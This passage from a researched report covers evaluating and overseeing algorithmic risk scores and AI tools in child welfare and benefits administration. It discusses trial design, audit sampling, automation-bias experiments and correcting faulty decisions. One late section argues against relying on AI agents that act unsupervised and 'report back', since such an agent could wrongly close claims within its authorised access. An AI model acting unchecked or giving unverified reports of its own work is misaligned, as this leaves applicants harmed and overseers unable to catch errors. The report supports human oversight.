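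The figure of 130,000 makes the study look larger than it is, because the main regressions use only 6,845 observations. Unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from separating morning and afternoon sessions before the launch, so they couldn't check whether the two had always differed, though they probably had. After the launch, morning teams accepted 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. The score's estimated effect is in the opposite direction to that 11-percentage-point gap in acceptance rates, and no larger. After controlling for supervisor, date and type of case, the researchers estimated that the investigation rate for low- and medium-risk referrals fell by about nine percentage points. They describe the overall effect as a slight decrease that was largely statistically insignificant.

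The score's effect shrank over time, even though teams consulted it more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or stopped taking it seriously. They also say the predictions may have become less accurate.

### Comparisons before and after adoption

Once an office has given a tool to everyone, researchers have to compare decisions made before and after it was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues did this in Allegheny County, where investigation is the default for the highest scores. Before the tool, screeners accepted referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

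A change that affected both groups equally, such as a staff shortage, would not explain a narrower gap between them. For removals, the researchers could also use the referrals that state law requires the county to investigate to check whether the gap was narrowing anyway, although the county has no records of these referrals from before 2015. The estimates would still be misleading if another reform in the same period affected Black and white families differently.

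*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states. The counties used risk scores during investigations to help decide whether maltreatment had occurred, not to screen incoming reports. Eiermann matched each investigation after a county adopted the scores with similar ones from before adoption in the same county.

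Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% overall. The fall was concentrated among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children, while confirmations rose among high-risk and poor children. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again within 12 months, although preventing repeat harm is one of the tools' main purposes. The effects varied between counties, so success in one county is only weak evidence that a tool will work in a neighbouring one. Eiermann controlled for local poverty, funding and workload, but a new child protection policy introduced alongside a tool could still have distorted the results.

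### Why the results differ

| Study | Stage of the case | What a high score triggers | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors' scrutiny of cases | Supervisor decides | Services, placements, later referrals |
| Grimon and Mills | Screening of reports | Team decides | Investigations; hospital visits for up to 20 months |
| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman | Screening of reports | Team decides | Investigations, discussion time, later contact |
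| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening of reports | Team decides | Investigations and their type, over nearly two years |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screening of reports | Investigation by default | Racial gaps in investigations and in removals within three months |
| Eiermann | Investigation | Extra review, in the most widely used tool | Confirmed maltreatment, and again within 12 months |

The stage of the case determines what staff can do with a score. A screening team can only decide whether someone visits the family. A supervisor later in the process can add services or seek a placement, and has more facts to consider alongside the score. In the two studies of later stages, by Baron and colleagues and by Eiermann, high-risk children did receive more intervention.

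A tool's effect also seems to depend on how strongly the rules tie decisions to its score. In the counties studied by Grimon and Mills and by Haim and Vaithianathan, a high score did not trigger any action, and neither pair of researchers found more investigations of high-risk children. Allegheny County attaches a default to its highest scores, and decisions there changed mostly in cases with those scores. Kentucky's bail recommendation also changed decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan write that agencies must choose between an optional tool that has little effect and a rule that reduces discretion. They suggest investigating high-risk referrals unless the team gives reasons not to.

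A trial can miss an effect if it measures too few outcomes. If Grimon and Mills had measured only the share of reports that teams investigated, they would have concluded that the score did nothing. Short follow-up can lead to an overestimate, because a three-month trial in Haim and Vaithianathan's county would have measured the effect at its strongest.

The six studies can't show how much each of these differences contributes, because the counties differ in all of them at once. An office could learn more from a trial that none of the six ran, with three groups: no score, a score for information, and the same score with a default attached.

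### What to compare and what to randomise

The comparison group should receive the service that people would get without the change. For a new tool, that usually means current practice, including its faults. The benefits office already uses its score, so it could compare a threshold of 17 and 15-minute checks with a threshold of 14 and six-minute checks. Both arrangements use the same hours, the same version of the tool and the same ground rule apart from the threshold. If the office gave the second group extra staff, it couldn't tell whether the threshold or the staff had caused any difference in results.

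Random assignment is the best way to make the groups alike in everything else. James Bell Associates' *Conducting Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Welfare Practice Settings* (2013) notes that organisations that rate evidence, including one set up by the US Department of Education, treat it as the most rigorous design. The office still has to choose what to assign.

| Assigned at random | Advantage | Main danger |
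|---|---|---|
| Applications | Needs the fewest cases | A person who applies twice can land in both groups |
| Households | Repeat applications stay in one group | The same officials still work in both groups |
| Officials or teams | Working habits stay separate | With few officials, one group may get the better ones |
| Sessions or days | Easy to organise | Repeat applicants switch groups |

The two Colorado trials handled repeat referrals differently. According to Grimon and Mills, Douglas County randomised by team and day, so a family could be in the comparison group in March and the score group in May. If each referral had an even chance of falling in either group, a team would see the score at least once for 75% of families with two referrals and 87.5% of those with three. The groups therefore grow more alike as the trial goes on, which hides any lasting effect. Grimon and Mills kept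 each household in its first group, which was important because the average child in their trial had 2.2 referrals.

Spillover through staff is harder to prevent. An official who has learned from scores what a risky file looks like may apply that knowledge to files without scores, and the trial will then underestimate the scores' effect. The plan that Grimon and Mills entered in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics trials, includes a check for this. They counted the characters teams typed about each case, partly to see whether the tool changed the effort staff put into comparison cases.

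In the benefits office, an official who spends the morning on six-minute checks may rush the 15-minute ones after lunch. Separate pools of officials would avoid that, but skill can vary a lot between officials. Research by Baron and colleagues, summarised in the American Economic Association programme, compared child protection investigators who handled similar cases. When an investigator of well above average skill (one standard deviation) left a child at home, the child was about 20% less likely to suffer later maltreatment. The office could therefore assign each household to a threshold at random, give each threshold its own pool of officials, and have the pools swap halfway through. It would exclude the first two weeks after the start and after the swap from the results, because people would still be adjusting.

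The pools should have a similar mix of experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that newer workers at one child abuse hotline followed the score more closely than staff who had made decisions before the tool arrived. So a trial with mostly senior officials may underestimate how closely the office will follow the score after a few years of turnover.

Finally, the analyst should compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not officials opened the score. Staff choose when to consult a tool, and they may do so mainly in worrying cases. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams accepted 46% of the referrals for which they used the score and 39% of the others, but this difference doesn't show that the score led them to accept more. Comparing whole groups dilutes the measured effect. If officials consult the score in 73% of cases and it helps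 only in those, a true gain of ten points appears as about seven.

### Finding out about cases nobody acted on

If an official clears a claim in six minutes and the office pays it, the records will count that decision as correct unless an error comes to light later. In child protection, nobody visits the family after a team screens out a report, so a child who is being harmed can look the same in the data as one who is safe. Likewise, once a child enters foster care, nobody can observe whether the parents would have harmed them at home.

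Researchers sometimes fill this gap with later decisions by the same agency, which can be circular. For example, Rittenhouse and colleagues find that errors fell for both Black and white children, but they count a screened-out referral as an error if the child is later removed from home. A child whom nobody visits is unlikely to be removed, whatever is happening at home.

Outside records are better. Grimon and Mills obtained hospital data from all of Colorado, so they could follow children whether or not the county had investigated, including those who moved elsewhere in the state. But hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment, because most injured children were hurt by accident and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit. The records also ended in June 2022, only three months after the last children entered the trial.

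A benefits office has an easier task, because it can audit paid claims. It takes a random sample from both groups, including applications that nobody flagged, and has a second official check each one fully. That official shouldn't know the score, the group or the first official's decision. Allegheny County similarly doesn't show the score to investigators or caseworkers after the decision to investigate, so it can't influence their findings about the family (Allegheny County, 2024).

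The main outcome, taken from the audit, is the share of serious errors that officials catch before the office decides the application. The office should also record wrong refusals, waiting times for sound applications and the time spent on each check, all broken down by age group.

### Whether it is fair to experiment on applicants

A trial deliberately treats similar people differently. It seems wrong to withhold the score from some families for 17 months if it protects children, and wrong to supply it if it leads teams to investigate innocent families. Both objections are partly answered by the fact that an office that doesn't know which is true has no good reason to think either group is better off. Giving the tool to everyone at once is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. Amsterdam learned from a live pilot that its supposedly corrected model had a new bias, and full adoption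 would have exposed many more people to it.

This argument holds only while the office is uncertain, and even then a trial must follow the law. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, state law required an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score. The researchers never tested the algorithm without human judgement, because doing so was neither legal nor practical. When the trial ended, the tool became available for every child.

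Consent is the harder problem. A parent reported for abuse can't choose how the county screens the report, and in the county Grimon and Mills studied, many of the families whose reports were screened out never learned about them. A benefits office can and should tell applicants about the trial, offer them the usual process instead, and keep the hardship rule in both groups. It should record any refusals before it assigns households to groups. Otherwise, people who dislike the new arrangement will leave only one group, and the two groups will no longer be alike.

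US federal agencies have an official route for small trials. The Office of Management and Budget exempts pilots of a proposed use of AI from the minimum practices for high-impact uses on four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed decision;
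- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption is reasonable, since an agency can't have real-world evidence before its first trial. But the memorandum gives no figure for "limited", and an agency can keep a tool exempt by calling it a pilot, as may have happened with the licence plate tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A genuine trial has an end date, a comparison and a decision that depends on the result. It should also keep any safeguard that doesn't interfere with the comparison. Applicants in a pilot need a way to appeal as much as anyone else does, and errors found by testing the tool beforehand do far less harm than errors that affect the money people need for rent.

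### How many cases the benefits office needs

Officials currently catch 50% of serious errors. On paper a threshold of 14 would raise that to 75%, but rushed checks might bring it down to 70% or 60%. The office needs enough cases to tell a real rise from luck. The usual formula for the number of error cases in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of errors that officials catch now, and p₂ is the share the office wants to be able to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The square of their sum is 2.8² = 7.84.

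For a rise from 50% to 60%, the square brackets contain 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the difference squared is 0.01. So n = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, which rounds up to 385. For a rise to 70%, the brackets contain 0.46 and the difference squared is 0.04, so n is 91. Serious errors occur in 5% of applications, so the office has to audit 20 applications on average to find one.

| Rise to detect | Error cases per group | Audited applications per group | Auditing time, both groups |
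|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 7,700 | 3,850 hours |
| 50% to 70% | 91 | 1,820 | 910 hours |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times the work. The larger trial would take more than seven times as many hours as the office spends on checks in a year. The smaller trial could reliably detect only a large effect. If the 91 errors in each group showed a rise from 50% to 60%, the office would have spent 910 hours without learning whether the change helped, because the margin of error would run from a fall of four points to a rise of 24.

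A better plan is to audit only where the two groups differ, leaving out applications with scores from 1 to 13, which get no check under either threshold. The remaining quarter of applications contains 750 of the 1,000 serious errors a year, or 15 in every 100 applications. Officials now catch 500 of those 750 errors (67%), and catching 600 would raise the rate to 80%. By the formula, each group then needs 169 error cases, or about 1,130 audited applications. Both groups together need about 565 hours of auditing and five and a half months of incoming applications. This assumes that the lower threshold does not change how officials handle unflagged applications, which the office could check with a small extra sample.

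All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the office gave each official only one threshold, the cases would be clustered by official, because some officials catch more errors than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of error cases per official and ρ measures how alike one official's results are. With 20 error cases each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The first trial in the table would then need about 15,000 audited applications per group, or a year and a half of everything the office receives. If the pools swap thresholds halfway, every official works under both, which removes most of this increase.

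### Stopping the trial and using the result

The office should write down in advance what would end the trial early, and name someone outside the project to watch the figures. The head of benefits, who may switch off the scoring tool, would act on that person's advice. The triggers might be:

- a fault that shows officials the wrong score or puts households in the wrong group;
- any refusal that rests on the score alone;
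- an average delay of more than ten working days for sound applications in either group;
- a gap of more than three points between age groups in the share of sound applications wrongly flagged, confirmed on a second batch of files.

A fault, or a refusal based on the score, should pause the trial the same day. Ending the trial early because of a promising result calls for more caution. If the analyst tests the main outcome five times during the trial and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% standard, the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises to about 14%. It is safer to plan a single early test, halfway through, with a much stricter standard for stopping.

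The office should also decide beforehand how it will respond to each possible result. The earlier figure of 11 people delayed for each extra error found assumed that officials would catch every flagged error. The lower threshold delays the same 2,750 extra people a year however many errors officials catch, so the figure would rise to about 14 if the trial showed that they caught 70% of errors, and to more than 27 if they caught 60%. A manager who would delay 11 people to find one error might well refuse to delay 27, and should say so before the results arrive.

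## Choosing which outputs people check and how they check them

Suppose the benefits office decides, based on the field trial, to keep its threshold of 17 and its 15-minute checks. The threshold is a routing rule, meaning that it determines which outputs go to a person for checking. It sends 2,000 applications a year to an official and lets the other 18,000 through. A different rule would send different applications, but any rule can fail if the official has no good way to tell whether an output is wrong.

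### What each routing rule misses

Checking every application would take 5,000 hours a year. If the office announced full checking without hiring anyone, its present 500 hours would allow 90 seconds per application, enough time to do little more than click "approve".

Under a rule based on stakes, an official checks a file when the decision could seriously hurt someone. The office's rule for summaries works this way, since officials must open the original documents before they refuse, reduce or stop a payment. This uses scarce time sensibly, but somebody has to recognise the stakes in advance. An applicant who forgot to claim a disability supplement gets what they asked for, so the decision looks harmless. The label "incomplete" looks clerical, but it can close a claim.

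Some systems attach a confidence figure to each output, and an office can have people check only the outputs below a chosen figure. (The benefits office's score is different because it estimates the chance of an error in the application, not the chance that the tool is wrong.) This rule misses mistakes the system makes with high confidence. The figure can also be sensitive to the setup. In Yorke's test, the share of labels sent to review ranged from 0.9% to 41% across setups. Showing the figure to reviewers may reduce the effort they put in. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. An office that uses confidence to choose what people check should probably hide the figure from reviewers.

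A random sample is a poor way to find errors. Among the benefits office's unflagged applications, it takes 36 checks, or nine hours, to find one error. Random sampling is useful for measuring how common errors are, so it works best alongside another rule.

| Routing rule | Hours a year | Serious errors in the checked files | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,000 | 1,000 | Whatever tired officials overlook |
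| High stakes | 15 minutes for each refusal or cut | Unknown without an audit | Harm that looks like a routine payment |
| Low stated confidence | Varies with the setup | Unknown without an audit | Confident mistakes |
| Score of 17 or more | 500 | 500 | The other 500 |
| Random sample of 1,040 unflagged files | 260 | About 29 | Nearly all individual errors |
| Score of 17 or more, plus the random sample | 760 | About 529 | About 471, but the office knows roughly how many |

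Someone also has to decide which official checks which file. In a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*) had either managers or an algorithm draw up each analyst's list of cases. The algorithm's lists reduced on-time completion by five percentage points. Suggested completion dates, randomised separately, raised it by about four points. A team leader who knows which official understands self-employed income should probably keep allocating the checks.

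### Auditing files that nobody suspects

Missed cases are hard to find without random sampling. People who are overpaid seldom complain, and people who have never heard of a supplement can't complain about not getting it. Checking the flagged files more carefully doesn't uncover errors in the unflagged ones. Officials will find some errors if they pull unflagged files that look odd to them, but the number will depend on what they consider odd, and only a random sample represents all 18,000 files.

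The quantity to estimate is the share of unflagged applications that contain a serious error, which is 500 out of 18,000, or 2.8%. (The tool's failure rate on serious errors is much higher, at 50%.) The number of files needed is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected share, d is the margin of error the office will accept, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. If p is 0.028 and d is 0.01 (one percentage point), n = 3.84 × 0.027 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,040 files. That is 20 files a week, and at 15 minutes per file the audit takes 260 hours a year.

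The sample should contain about 29 errors. The office could then estimate that between 1.8% and 3.8% of unflagged applications contain an error, or between 320 and 680 missed cases a year. The tool could therefore be catching anywhere from 42% to 61% of all serious errors. The audit can't show whether the tool catches more than half, but it would show if the tool missed three in four. Halving the margin of error would take more than 1,000 hours.

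Small audits can be falsely reassuring. A sample of 50 unflagged files has about one chance in four of containing no serious error, and a manager could easily report that result as evidence that nothing is wrong. Even under the full plan, three months of files give a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points, so a moderate rise in missed cases could take most of a year to detect.

A computer should draw the sample of files to check, since officials who choose their own tend to avoid the thick ones. These checks must also be as thorough as those on flagged files. If auditors skim, they will find few errors and the tool will look better than it is.

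### Experiments with officials

An official who receives a file may trust the AI output too much or too little. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places where the officer could cut off the suspects' escape. Some recommendations matched what experience would suggest, such as a spot near the motorway after a cash machine robbery, and others did not. Some recommendations also came with a one-sentence explanation.

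Officers rated their trust in the advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, trust averaged 5.26 for advice that matched their professional judgement and 4.73 for advice that went against it. With an explanation, the lower figure was 4.98, but the overall effect of explanations was small enough to be chance. A gap of half a point is too small to support the researchers' claim that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought, especially as trust in conflicting advice was still above the middle of the scale. Still, an explanation may not persuade staff to accept a correct but surprising output. And if an officer and the system make the same mistake, the officer is unlikely to catch it.

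Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested directly for automation bias. Their participants played school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a performance score, and the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Among 605 Dutch citizens, most went with the written evaluation, while 11.5% followed the score when it came from the algorithm and 11.9% when it came from the consultants.

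A second experiment tested for selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants followed the score, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The evidence is thin, because this gap is statistically significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no significant difference.

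The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021. The Dutch government had resigned weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that took nationality into account and wrongly accused many families of fraud. The civil servants were less likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from consultants, and less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more cautious. This is plausible because civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms treated the two sources about equally. If so, the caution may fade as people forget the scandal.

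More recent experiments are less reassuring. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10. They could see which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so they could work out that the mark should have been 8 in one version and 2 in the other. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI system had given it ended up about 1.6 points from the correct mark on average, compared with about 1.4 points for teachers who believed a colleague had given it. The regression estimate of this increase is 22%, while the raw averages differ by 14%. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers believed it came from a colleague or an AI system.

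If benefits officials behave like the teachers, they will find it harder to correct an AI output that is unfair to the applicant than one that is too generous. The teachers' overall performance is at least as worrying, because they removed only about half of the error even with a colleague's mark and the correct answers in front of them.

In 2026, Digital Health Insights reported experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to an invented treatment. Doctors kept to its labels despite evidence that the patients hadn't healed. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes an experiment in which recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. They probably couldn't have done much better by checking one case at a time, because discrimination often shows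 up only when people compare many decisions.

### The Allegheny score fault

Allegheny County's child welfare office went through a similar test by accident. After the county launched its screening tool in August 2016, database queries sometimes returned zeros for information the county held, so the tool displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 10,946 referrals in which screeners had a choice. Screeners had seen the correct score in only 2,458 (22%). The displayed score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though often not by much.

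The tool should have required a supervisor's approval to screen out any of 2,849 of these referrals, but it displayed that requirement for only 891. Screeners investigated roughly three in four whether or not the requirement appeared. They were also more likely to investigate a referral whose displayed score was too low than a comparable one with the correct score. Those investigations led to services or a reopened case more often, which suggests that the screeners had recognised real risks.

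The fault also made the approval requirement appear in 41 referrals where it should not have. Screeners seem to have investigated these more often than similar referrals, and to have achieved less by doing so. Forty-one cases are too few to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the idea that a default makes people more likely to accept the tool's errors.

The fault didn't affect referrals at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the others in other ways. Many displayed scores were also nearly right, so a screener could follow one and still make a good decision. Screeners could also override a wrong score without noticing that the tool was broken. The wrong scores continued until about the end of 2017, while screeners worked around them one family at a time.

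Fogliato and colleagues suggest that screeners may have benefited from hearing the call themselves and being able to open the county's full records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. It may also have helped that many had learned the job before the tool arrived and that the screen showed only a score, with no explanation. A list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have convinced screeners that they didn't need to look at the records.

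### How screeners adjusted for the tool's flaws

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the same office's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with every referral scoring 15 or more investigated. Under the tool alone, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine points. The tool's gap is unusually large at a threshold of 15, but it was larger than the staff's at every threshold the researchers tried from 10 upwards.

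In 2021 the researchers also watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Staff knew that the score didn't properly reflect the current allegation. One caseworker wanted to investigate a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's mental health medicine, although the tool recommended screening it out. Another expected a high score because of a family's long history with public services, and the tool gave a 20. This caseworker still wanted to screen the report out, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

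It is less clear whether these adjustments improved decisions overall. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By that measure, staff were right 46.5% of the time, and the tool alone would have been right 51.0%. Staff replied that they were asking whether there was food in the house and whether the child was safe now, not trying to predict removals. That is a fair answer, but it leaves no good measure of who was right. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that decisions improved either, because the families' actual needs may have differed.

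### Why people catch some errors and not others

The least favourable evidence on overrides comes from bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most overrode it no better than at random, according to the working paper. Like the Allegheny screeners, the judges were experienced and had information the algorithm lacked, so experience and extra information can't be enough on their own to make overrides reliable.

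The kind of error probably matters more. In Allegheny the tool had calculated scores from wrong facts, and screeners could open records that contained the right ones. By contrast, a bail judge who overrides a correctly calculated score is trying to predict better than a statistical model, which people are generally bad at. Organisations should therefore ask officials whether the output rests on correct and complete facts, which is a much better question than whether they agree with the score.

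When people see the tool's output may also affect how well they check it. Allegheny caseworkers assessed the report and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. The Greek teachers started from somebody else's mark, and most didn't adjust it far enough. The school board participants had no prior view, but they could easily see that two sources conflicted, and they had to choose one. In a benefits file, the conflicting document may be 40 pages down, and an official who has already seen the score has less reason to look for it.

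None of these studies varied all of these features separately, so this explanation is a best guess. It also has to allow for what Fogliato and colleagues describe as mixed evidence on asking people to decide before they see a recommendation.

### Designing the 15-minute check

Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners in US agencies will predictably lean on risk scores or drift towards familiar kinds of fraud, and that agencies should treat this as a design problem. The benefits office has an obvious design problem because an official who receives only flagged applications knows before opening a file that it has a high score.

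The office can use the audit to avoid this problem. Each week it can mix its 20 unflagged files with about 38 flagged ones and hide which is which. About one file in six will contain a serious error. The office pays the audited applicants on time and hides the payment date from the official until they have recorded a finding.

1. For about eight minutes, the official reads the application, the income evidence and the applicant's messages, with the score and the AI summary hidden.
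2. The official records a provisional finding, either "sound" or a specific error, and names the document behind it.
3. The screen shows the score and the facts the tool used, such as "income: £0". The official compares those facts with the documents.
4. The official keeps or changes the finding and records the fact that settled it.

A drawback of judging first is that people defend their first view, as the Douglas County teams did. Step 3 is meant to limit this by having the official compare facts, which they can do without admitting they were wrong. If the tool has recorded an income of zero but the file contains a payslip, the official should also tell the analyst, since the same fault may affect other applicants.

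The order also helps to prevent double counting. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. A benefits official who notices a missing payslip and then sees a high score could make the same mistake and feel doubly sure, although the score may be high only because the payslip is missing. A separate source, such as the tax authority's earnings record, would be real confirmation.

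Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case is usually best handled by either a person or the AI system alone, and rarely by a person assisted by AI. A benefits office can't leave refusals to the AI system alone, because they need an official's own reasons. But it could leave the score out of the check if a trial showed that step 3 added nothing.

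When the finding would leave the applicant worse off, a second person should make the decision. If two officials work independently and each misses one error in five, both will miss the same error only one time in 25. In practice they will do worse, because errors that are hard for one person to spot are often hard for another. They will do much worse if the second official simply reads the first one's conclusion, so the team leader should open the documents before looking at that conclusion. Even if all 500 errors in flagged files needed a second reading, this would add only 125 hours a year.

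Recording a decision should take the same effort whether the official agrees or disagrees with the tool, so that paperwork doesn't discourage disagreement. One sentence naming a document is enough in both cases.

Fifteen minutes should be an average, not a limit. Fogliato and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely more on automated advice, and files from self-employed applicants with three sources of income create both. Managers should set the day's workload so that a difficult file can take 40 minutes without anyone having to explain the delay. They should also spread the checks among several officials, because anyone would become less attentive over a whole day of mostly sound files.

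### Checking summaries and drafts

Checking one of an AI system's outputs against another is a weak test because both can contain the same mistake. If an AI summary omits a claimant's stay in hospital and the system then drafts a refusal letter from that summary, an official who compares the two will find that they agree. Asking the system whether it left anything out only produces another account from the same source. A different model may help, but it can miss the same things, and it can't find a document that nobody gave it.

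Links to source documents are better because the official can click on a sentence and see where it came from. This lets the official catch invented facts and misquotations but not omissions, since a fact missing from the summary has no link.

Officials therefore have to check for both inventions and omissions. To find inventions, they take a sentence from the summary and look for it in the file. To find omissions, they start with the file. For each of the 20 applications audited each week, the official can write down the three facts that matter most to the award before opening the summary, then check whether it contains them. This adds a minute or two to each file and gives the office a running count of omissions from real work. Planting known errors would test the reviewers as well as the tool.

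The effort is worthwhile because these tools can be useful. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to US food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Caseworkers need a way to check the answers without relying on the chatbot to know which ones are accurate.

### When there are not enough staff

The full plan takes 760 hours a year, with 500 for the flagged applications and 260 for the audit. That is about half of one official's working year, or a little more with the second readings. This is modest for an office that handles 20,000 applications, but many public bodies are losing staff.

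In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it. According to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and "then report back to us". He would let them run without a person only under strict conditions, including minimal access rights, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the department's networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event, arguing that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences.

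Rojas's point about resources is reasonable, and a check that nobody carries out is worse than none if people rely on it. His conditions are security controls, which also make sense for IT work. They could stop an AI agent from opening a database it shouldn't use, but they wouldn't reveal that it had wrongly closed somebody's claim using its authorised access. For decisions about people, relying on a system's reports about its own work has the same weakness as checking a letter against its own summary.

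Treating review time as waste can also weaken oversight. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that systems meant to save time can make officials more likely to defer to them and less able to detect failures. If a summary saves ten minutes of reading but takes eight minutes to check properly, the net saving is two minutes. An office that has already cut posts because it expected to save ten minutes will have nobody to do the check.

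An office that is short of staff could check fewer files but do so properly, rather than pretend to check them all. Suppose cuts left the benefits office with 380 hours, half of what the plan needs. It could raise the threshold to 18 and check 1,300 flagged applications in 325 hours. Those contain 395 serious errors, or 79% of those it finds now. The remaining 55 hours would allow an audit of 220 unflagged files, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points instead of one. The office would miss more errors and have a less precise estimate of how many, but it could report both facts honestly. Dropping the audit altogether would be a mistake, even though no applicant would notice, because the office would lose its only measure of what the tool misses.

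An office can also use AI in fewer places, since each use needs its own checks. It might keep the score, which helps it find errors five times as fast as random checking, but drop the draft letters if they save little time once officials have checked them properly.

An office that is short of staff should stop using some tools and keep others, depending on what happens to an applicant when nobody checks. For the benefits office, a staff shortage is a reason to keep using its score to choose which cases to check, because random checks would find far fewer errors in the same hours. With the document check, a person is the only safeguard against wrongly closing an application. If the office can't spare anyone to review those files before they close, it should turn off automatic closure and leave the applications open.

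## Correcting wrong decisions and reopening affected cases

Even careful checks let some wrong decisions through. Suppose a benefits official finds that the tool recorded zero income for an applicant whose payslip shows £1,400. The official can correct this application in a few minutes, but the same fault has probably affected other applicants. In Allegheny County, faulty scores continued for more than a year while screeners dealt with them case by case.

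The office needs a procedure that leads from the first case to the rest:

1. Stop the harm in the case at hand, on the same day.
2. Decide whether the cause is the data, the model, the ground rule or the official.
3. Find every case that the same cause could have affected.
4. Reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to appeal.
5. Pay what the office owes, and compensate people for the harm.
6. Change the rule or the system, test the change and tell staff.

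Stopping the harm means paying money that is due, suspending recovery of any supposed debt and holding back letters the system is about to send. To protect new applicants too, the head of benefits could send every application with a recorded income of zero to an official until the analyst has fixed the fault.

### Finding the cause

The analyst can replay the case and change one thing at a time.

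| Cause | How to recognise it | Who else it may have affected |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The output becomes sensible once the analyst corrects the input | Everyone whose data arrived the same way |
| Model | The inputs are right, but outputs for one kind of case are wrong more often than the tests predicted | Similar cases scored by the same version |
| Ground rule | The output was right and the official followed the rule, but the result is still wrong | Every case decided under that version of the rule |
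| Official | A colleague who applies the same rule to the same file gets the right result | That official's similar cases |

The office's tool misses half of all serious errors even when it works as tested, so one missed case doesn't prove that the model is faulty. The decision still needs correcting, but the analyst should look for a pattern before blaming the model. Similarly, if three officials make the same mistake, the rule or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness.

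The Dutch childcare benefits scandal complicates the search for affected cases. An algorithm that uses nationality can single out a family unfairly even if officials then find a real mistake in the family's claim. A search for wrong final decisions would miss that family, because when the fault lies in how a model selects people, the affected group is everyone it selected that way.

### Reopening 800 cases

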